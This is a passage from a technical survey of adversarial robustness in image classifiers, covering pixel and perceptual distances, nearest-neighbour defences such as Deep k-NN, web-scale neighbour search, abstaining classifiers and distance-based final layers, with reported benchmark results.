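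Even a mathematical guarantee does not prevent the problem. One MNIST network was proven to have at least 87% accuracy under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered by 0.4, the network's label matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes of up to 0.4 never alter the right label.

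### Why robustness over too large a radius causes errors

Tramèr and colleagues explain these failures as follows. For any image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would make people see a different class. If a classifier gives the same answer under every change up to some ε larger than ε*, it also gives that answer for the changed image that people label differently, so it gets that image wrong. If ε is smaller than ε*, this error doesn't arise, but the classifier may still fail on larger changes that people ignore, such as shifts.

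Jacobsen and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which any ℓ2 budget large enough to allow faint noise also allows the object to be replaced. Adding the noise to a photograph of a tennis ball changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry changes it by 23.2.

The argument also limits what the existence theorem of Yang and colleagues can guarantee on MNIST. The theorem guarantees robustness up to a distance r only when the classes are at least 2r apart, counting images that nobody has collected. If an altered digit belongs to the class that people see in it, the successful changes of 0.3 mean that some classes are at most 0.3 apart. The theorem then guarantees robustness only up to 0.15, although the distances between collected images suggested that 0.3 was safe.

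MNIST contains no such altered digits, because its images are centred, upright and almost entirely black and white. A classifier can therefore score well using features that are reliable only on such data. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than one half, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains so when pixel values change by 0.4. When they added random shifts and rotations to adversarial training, networks agreed with people more often, but at large budgets they still agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

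A distance would avoid this problem if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying perfectly. With this distance, 1-NN would make no errors even if it stored only one example per class. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define such a distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

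### The case for small budgets

Defenders of pixel distance can reply that it only has to work for very small changes, not match human perception in general. If no change within the budget alters the correct label, every mistake an attack causes within it is a real one. Robustness at that budget is then a minimum requirement, even if it doesn't protect against shifts or larger changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced widely used attacks in three pixel norms, accepts that no distance measures perceived similarity perfectly.

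For CIFAR-10, the reply is convincing. The changes that misled people in Sharif and colleagues' study were 0.1 in ℓ∞, about three times the usual 8/255, and 6 in ℓ2, twelve times the 0.5 that RobustBench uses. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that labels can change at 25/255 and 32/255, but none for 8/255. The reply is much weaker for MNIST, where people changed their labels at the standard budget of 0.3.

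Tramèr and colleagues object that even small budgets do harm, because networks adversarially trained on MNIST with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people about the altered digits less often than an ordinary network did. But those digits had been changed by 0.3 or more. The result shows that meeting the minimum requirement can make a network worse on changes larger than its training budget, but the requirement could still be correct.

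### Learned perceptual distances

Sharif and colleagues found that structural similarity, the measure they used to guide their attacks, can also rate similar images as different and different images as similar, as pixel distance does. The original horse and its slightly moved copy scored only 0.36 out of 1, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89.

Newer perceptual distances compare the internal activations of a neural network. One of the best known is LPIPS, which *GreedyPixel* (2025) defines as

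LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ wₗ ‖φₗ(x)ₕᵥ − φₗ(y)ₕᵥ‖²

Here φₗ(x)ₕᵥ is the list of normalised activations at position (h, v) in layer l, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that layer. The weights wₗ are adjusted to match human judgements of similarity.

These distances rely on neural networks, so they have adversarial examples too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes attacks on two versions of LPIPS that change an image only slightly in ℓ2. The LPIPS distances between the original and attacked images were 1.74 and 3.12 times the average distance between different images in the dataset. In *R-LPIPS* (2023), ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.05 also produced large LPIPS distances between nearly identical pictures, but an adversarially trained version of LPIPS resisted the same attack.

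Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested newer distances in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used each distance to judge which of two pictures is more similar to a third, and compared the results with people's choices. Guessing would be right half the time. The attacker could change the third picture by up to 4/255 in ℓ∞.

| Distance | Agreement with people | Agreement under attack |
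|---|---|---|
| CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim, three networks tuned on human judgements | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim, designed to limit the effect of ℓ2 changes | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP, tuned on human judgements | 95.0% | 87.2% |

The attacker can reverse nearly every comparison made with ordinary CLIP or DreamSim. The last row shows that a perceptual distance can be both accurate and fairly robust, but this depends on the test. On another collection of small image patches with various kinds of damage, the same distance matched people's judgements 74.7% of the time without an attack and 29.2% of the time under attack.

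Croce and colleagues trained the robust versions of CLIP against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, so their perceptual distance still relies on pixel distance to define which changes it should ignore. This training also raised CLIP's agreement with people on unaltered pictures from 87.2% to 92.3%, which supports the view that very small pixel changes rarely matter to people.

A perceptual distance can also replace the pixel norm in the attacker's budget. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) proposes a simplified version of adversarial training with budgets measured in LPIPS, a perceptual distance. The full version is hard to apply to large datasets because even approximate attacks need about ten steps per image.

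Croce and colleagues also used perceptual distances in a nearest-neighbour filter for pornographic images. The filter gives each picture the label of the most similar of 1,500 stored images. An attacker who knew the network but not the stored images could change a picture by up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ to get it labelled safe. The filter's accuracy on pornographic pictures fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP and from 95.6% to 5.4% with DreamSim. With an adversarially trained CLIP, it fell from 92.2% to 75.0%.

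## Nearest-neighbour methods that use a network's features

On CIFAR-10, 1-NN in pixel space is too inaccurate to be useful, even if no attack could change its answers. A trained network's activations are better for comparing images, because training brings the activations of images in the same class closer together. Some defenders therefore search for neighbours among activations, hoping to combine the network's accuracy with the robustness of the nearest-neighbour rule. But the attacker still changes pixels, and the network determines how far the activations move in response.

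### The margin guarantee in feature space

Let f(x) be the list of activations for an image x, and let m(x) be its margin, now measured between activations instead of pixels. By the usual margin guarantee, 1-NN on these features keeps its answer as long as the features move by less than m(x)/2. To turn this into a guarantee about pixels, we need the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch any distance. A pixel change δ moves the features by at most L‖δ‖, so the answer is safe whenever

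‖δ‖ < m(x) / (2L)

Suppose an image's features are at distance 3 from the nearest training example of its own class and 8 from the nearest of any other class. The margin m(x) is 5, so the features can move by any distance less than 2.5 without changing the prediction. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of at least 2.5 in pixel space. If L is 26, the guarantee covers only changes below about 0.1, equivalent to brightening one MNIST pixel by a tenth of its range. Multiplying every activation by ten doesn't extend the guarantee, because it multiplies both m(x) and L by ten.

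The figure of 26 is realistic. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner measured how strongly small pixel changes can move the features of an ordinary MNIST network, and found an average factor of 26 around the test images. L is at least that large, because it must bound this factor at every point.

They also proved the bound for L = 1. To meet this condition, they built an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it) whose compressing half cannot increase the distance between any two inputs. They computed the guarantee for 1-NN at each layer.

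| Where 1-NN measures distance | Accuracy on MNIST | Average guaranteed radius (ℓ2) | Test images guaranteed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80% |
| Second layer | 97.2% | 0.78 | 76% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35% |
| Narrowest layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 27% |

Using features from the narrowest layer instead of pixels raises accuracy by less than a percentage point but cuts the guaranteed radius by more than half. The network can shrink distances but cannot stretch them, and it shrinks the gaps between classes too. MNIST is an unfavourable test for features because pixel distances already work well on it. Sitawarin and Wagner give no guaranteed radius for CIFAR-10, where features are most needed.

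### Deep k-NN and its credibility score

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use every layer of the network instead of choosing one. They reason that an adversarial image is close to its true class in the early layers and in the wrong class by the last, so its neighbours must change class somewhere in between. A classifier that checks the neighbours at each layer should detect the change.

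For each layer, Deep k-NN finds the 75 training images whose activations are most similar to those of the new image. The MNIST network has four layers, which gives 300 neighbours. For each possible label, the method counts how many of the 300 carry a different label. It then compares this count with the counts for 750 held-out images and their true labels:

p(label) = share of held-out images with at least as many disagreeing neighbours

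The prediction is the label with the highest p, and that p is the prediction's credibility. Suppose 285 of the 300 neighbours are 6s and 15 are other digits. If 300 of the 750 held-out digits have at least 15 neighbours whose labels differ from their own, the credibility of the prediction "6" is 300/750, or 0.4.

Deep k-NN classified 99.1% of unattacked digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the network alone. It was better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. It gave pictures of letters, which belong to no digit class, an average credibility of 6%, while the network's average confidence on them was 33%.

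Deep k-NN's accuracy varied widely between attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on MNIST, the network's accuracy was 0.7% and Deep k-NN's was 94.4%. Against an attack that took 100 small steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the network's was again 0.7%, but Deep k-NN's was only 16.8%. Papernot and McDaniel computed both attacks against the network alone. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the network's boundary, so a classifier with a slightly different boundary will often recover the right label. The 94.4% is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks aimed at Deep k-NN itself.

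Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep k-NN against an attack on the network's features. It picks a guide image, the image of another class with the most similar first-layer activations, and alters the input until its own first-layer activations resemble the guide's. This fooled Deep k-NN on 19.6% of MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel found that many of the altered images looked ambiguous or like the wrong digit even to people, and took this as a sign of robustness. But the attack is more restrictive than necessary, because an attacker can change the answer by bringing enough neighbours of the wrong class close, without imitating any one image.

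### A smooth substitute for the vote

Most attacks on networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the error. A neighbour vote has no useful gradient, because a tiny change usually leaves the same k neighbours in place and the vote doesn't move at all. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the vote with a smooth function. A training image votes if its distance from the input is below a threshold η, so they scored each image by

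1 / (1 + e^(−4(distance − η)))

This score is close to 0 for an image well inside the threshold and close to 1 for one well outside it. At half a unit inside it is 0.12, and at half a unit outside it is 0.88. The attack changes the input to lower the total score of a set of guide points, which are nearby training images of one wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner chose the class whose average image was closest to the input. They set η to the average distance from a training image to its k-th neighbour. Against Deep k-NN, the attack adds up the scores over all layers, using distances between activations.

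The table shows their results on MNIST with k = 75. Each cell gives the remaining accuracy and the average ℓ2 size of the successful changes.

| Attack | k-NN on pixels | Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| Step towards the average image of another class | 5.9%, size 8.6 | 13.1%, size 4.4 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's attack | – | 16.0%, size 3.5 |
| Gradient attack | 9.9%, size 6.6 | 0.0%, size 2.2 |

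The difference between the two attacks on Deep k-NN was even larger under ℓ∞ limits. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was 88.9% under Papernot and McDaniel's attack and 17.4% under the gradient attack. At 0.3, Papernot and McDaniel's attack succeeded on a fifth of the digits, while the gradient attack succeeded on all of them.

The gradient attack was still weak against k-NN on pixels. In their defence paper a few months later, Sitawarin and Wagner fooled a pixel-space k-NN with the same k using changes that averaged 3.1, less than half the earlier figure of 6.6. Their ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 0.2 left it 85% accurate, although the exact attack of Wang and colleagues had already reduced 1-NN to 73% with a limit of 0.1. The larger k may explain some of this difference, but the weakness of the attack probably explains more.

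A system could also refuse any input with a low credibility score. Refusing everything below 0.1 stopped most of the adversarial digits, but it let through 28% of those made with a budget of 0.2 and 43% of those made with 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility. The threshold also cut accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.2%.

A later version did, and the result is more favourable to Deep k-NN. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* reports that the average ℓ2 change had to grow from 1.75 to 3.39 to reach a credibility of 0.275, and to 4.03 to reach the maximum. Changes that large were plainly visible and made the digit resemble the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner think the credibility score may be good at filtering out ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, but acknowledge that a better attack could prove them wrong.

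### Sitawarin and Wagner's defence, and their retest of it

Between the two attack papers, Sitawarin and Wagner proposed a defence that runs k-NN on the activations of a single layer, and they compared several ways of training the network. The "change needed" below is the average ℓ2 size of the changes their 2019 attack used to fool k-NN on MNIST. Sensitivity is the stretching factor introduced above, averaged over test images.

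| Features | Accuracy | Change needed | Local intrinsic dimension | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 | 12.9 | 1 |
| Ordinary network | 98.7% | 2.11 | 8.5 | 26.2 |
| Network trained to cluster each class | 99.4% | 1.71 | 7.0 | 37.8 |
| Autoencoder | 95.1% | 3.07 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Network adversarially trained in ℓ2 | 97.3% | 3.04 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The paper's main result was a score of 3.07, which the autoencoder reached without using labels. But k-NN on raw pixels scored slightly higher and was almost as accurate. The autoencoder's sensitivity was only 1.5, so its features may have been little more than another version of the pixels. The adversarially trained network is more interesting, because its features raised accuracy by nearly three points over pixels while barely reducing measured robustness.

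The table is also evidence against intrinsic dimension as an explanation. Amsaleg and colleagues' theory predicts that nearest-neighbour methods become more fragile as the dimension rises. But in the table, the autoencoder has the highest dimension and is among the most robust, while the network trained to cluster each class has nearly the lowest dimension and is the most fragile. Sensitivity fits the results better, although it depends on the scale of the activations and isn't strictly comparable between networks.

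On CIFAR-10, k-NN on most unsupervised features was too inaccurate to be worth testing. With an adversarially trained network, the average change needed to fool k-NN was 2.30, compared with 1.24 for the same network with its normal final layer, and both were about 80% accurate. With an ordinary network, using k-NN reduced the change needed from 0.21 to 0.14. However, Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the networks with Carlini and Wagner's method and the k-NN versions with their own heuristic, and k-NN would also look more robust if the heuristic were a weaker attack. They saw signs of this on MNIST, where a slow attack that uses only the predicted labels fooled one k-NN version with much smaller changes than the gradient attack had found.

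In 2020 they improved the attack in several ways. The old score was almost flat far from the threshold. The new one is zero when a guide point is inside the threshold and grows with distance beyond it, so distant guide points still pull on the input. Half of the guide points now come from the true class, and the attack pushes the input away from them. The attack also updates the guide points and the threshold as the input moves, and restarts from nearby images of other classes.

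They compared the new attack with Yang and colleagues' methods on 3s and 5s from MNIST, with 1,000 training images of each. For k = 1, the exact search found an average change of 2.48 in about 30 hours. The new attack found 2.75 in five minutes, and the old attack found 3.43. For k = 5, the new attack found 3.09, and Yang and colleagues' approximate search found 3.25 after 44 hours.

They then retested the feature-based defences on 100 MNIST digits that each classifier had labelled correctly:

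| Classifier | Accuracy | Change needed, 2019 attack | Change needed, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN on pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep k-NN, ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep k-NN, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer k-NN, ordinary network | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Single-layer k-NN, adversarially trained network | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |

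Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a change of 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained network with its normal final layer, which had an accuracy of 96.5%. No nearest-neighbour method in the comparison was as robust, though several were more accurate. Single-layer k-NN had appeared more robust than this network under the 2019 attack.

Sitawarin and Wagner retested the single-layer version of their own defence, but not the autoencoder version behind the 3.07, or anything on CIFAR-10. The claim that k-NN helps on CIFAR-10 is therefore untested against the better attack. If the CIFAR-10 figure fell by the same proportion as the one in the last row of the table, it would be about 1.8, still above the 1.24 of the network alone.

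On MNIST, k-NN was less robust when it used features from ordinary networks than when it used pixels (1.5 to 1.8, compared with 2.19). Adversarially training the network closed this gap, but adding k-NN on top did not increase robustness further. The new attack's figures for k-NN are more likely to be too high than too low, since it was off by 11% in the one case where Sitawarin and Wagner could check it against the exact answer.

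### Searching billions of images

A new picture should have closer neighbours in a larger collection of images. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) applied this idea in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, using neighbours that need no labels so that the collection can be huge. They assume that an adversarial change moves a photograph away from the set of pictures that a camera could produce. To undo the change, their system finds the 50 most similar real photographs in feature space and averages the network's predictions for them, with more weight on confident ones. It never uses the network's prediction for the attacked image itself.

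They tested this on ImageNet with perturbations whose ℓ2 norm was 6% of the image's. For an image with typical pixel values of 0.5, that is a change of about 8/255 per value. The attacker knew the network but not the defence.

| Image collection | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 3.8% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% |
| 1 billion social-media images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% |
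| 50 billion social-media images chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% |

Each doubling of the collection added roughly the same number of percentage points. Searches that used features from earlier layers were less accurate to begin with but lost less accuracy as the attack grew stronger.

Dubey and colleagues then tested a new, stronger attack in which the attacker knows about the defence. The attacker looks up the image's neighbours and changes the pixels so that the image's features move away from those of its neighbours. The defence gave only limited protection when the attacker had the network and the same billion images. It still worked when the attacker had a different collection of the same size, but it weakened rapidly as the overlap between the two collections grew. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a secret collection is insecure in principle, but argue that in practice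 few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images.

Later evidence weakens this reply. An attacker who also didn't know the stored images defeated the version of Croce and colleagues' pornography filter built on ordinary CLIP. An attacker who knows the network can move an image's features a long way, which may be enough to change its neighbours in almost any collection. Adversarially training the network, without changing the retrieval step, preserved most of the filter's accuracy.

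Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 retest included a small MNIST version of Dubey and colleagues' method. With an ordinary network, an average change of 1.26 was enough to fool it, less than the 1.40 needed for the network without any defence. They did not test the ImageNet system and caution that it might do better.

### Classifiers that may refuse to answer

A classifier can also use a neighbour search to detect when an input is far from every training example, and then decline to answer. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that this option makes a decisive difference under one model of attack.

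In their model, the attacker can move an image's features any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. In the simplest case, the subspace is a random line through the image's features. The unlimited distance represents a network with a very large Lipschitz constant.

Every classifier that never abstains fails against this attacker. In a ball in feature space so large that all the data lie near its centre, at least one class fills no more than half of the volume. From an image of that class, a random direction leads to a point with another label about half the time, however far apart the classes are. A classifier with a flat boundary does even worse, because nearly every line crosses the boundary.

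The proposed classifier assigns the label of the nearest training image if that image is within a distance τ, and otherwise outputs "don't know". To cause an error, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training image of another class. If the nearest such image is r away and there are n features, the chance that a random line passes within τ of it is of order (τ/r)^(n−1). With τ = 1 and r = 10, this chance is about 6% in two dimensions and 0.5% in three, and each further dimension reduces it roughly tenfold. Real networks have hundreds of features, so the total risk stays negligible even with many thousands of training images.

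The experiments represented each CIFAR-10 image by 512 features from a network trained with labels to place images of the same class close together. The attacker could change each image's features only along one random line.

| Classifier | Error, no attack | "Don't know", no attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear final layer | 5.6% | – | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour within τ = 2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 33.4% |
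| Same, without training images less than 2 from another class | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The 33.4% shows that the classes were not cleanly separated in feature space. Removing the training images closest to other classes, much as adversarial pruning does in pixel space, solved most of the problem but caused a few refusals.

Refusals don't count as errors, so an error rate of 4.8% under attack does not mean that robust accuracy is 95.2%. An attacker who can move features any distance can always force a "don't know". The guarantee suits a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person, but not one that must act immediately.

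The random direction is a much stronger assumption. Balcan and colleagues suggest that it could represent changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, which the attacker does not design feature by feature. But the theorem does not protect against the gradient attacks on Deep k-NN, in which the attacker chooses a direction that moves the features towards training images of a particular wrong class.

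### Distances in the final layer

A network can also classify by distance without storing any training images. The final layer of an ordinary classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) instead gives each class a centre in feature space and picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features in ℓ2 distance.

Wang argues that the ordinary score is more sensitive than distance. In an ImageNet network, an image's features are almost at right angles to the weights of most classes, so most scores are close to zero and a small shift changes them by a large proportion. For example, if the features have length 10 and the weights have length 1, at an angle of 88°, the score is 0.35. Moving the features by 1 along the weights raises it to 1.35. The distance to a centre of length 10 in the same direction as the weights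 is about 14, and the same shift changes it by at most 1, or 7%.

However, a classifier's answer depends on which score is highest, and the proportional change in one score doesn't determine that. With fixed centres, the boundaries are flat, like those between Voronoi cells, and an ordinary final layer with suitable weights would give the same answer for every input. A distance-based layer can therefore make a network more robust only by changing the features or the boundary that training produces.

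The experiments are mixed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, replacing the final layer of a robust network with a plain distance layer raised accuracy under one attack by 4.6 percentage points. On ImageNet, the same replacement in another network lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang's main proposal is a hybrid, which blends each class's long-term centre with a temporary one computed from the current batch of images, using the ordinary layer's predictions as labels. He added it to existing adversarially trained networks:

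| Data and budget (ℓ∞) | Networks | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4 | +1.6 to +5.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 3 | +0.4 to +1.8 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 4 | +1.5 to +2.7 points |

The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. When Wang kept the hybrid design but replaced the distances with ordinary scores, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell to 55.3%, which suggests that the distances matter in this design.

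Like k-NN, the hybrid is hard to attack because its gradients are unreliable. Its temporary centres jump whenever a prediction in the batch changes. Wang therefore reports the lowest accuracy across several attacks. Some target the ordinary final layer or a smoothed copy of the hybrid and then transfer to the real one, and another uses no gradients. These precautions are sensible, but most of the gains are only one to three points. On MNIST, a better attack reduced the measured robustness of Sitawarin and Wagner's defence by more than a fifth.
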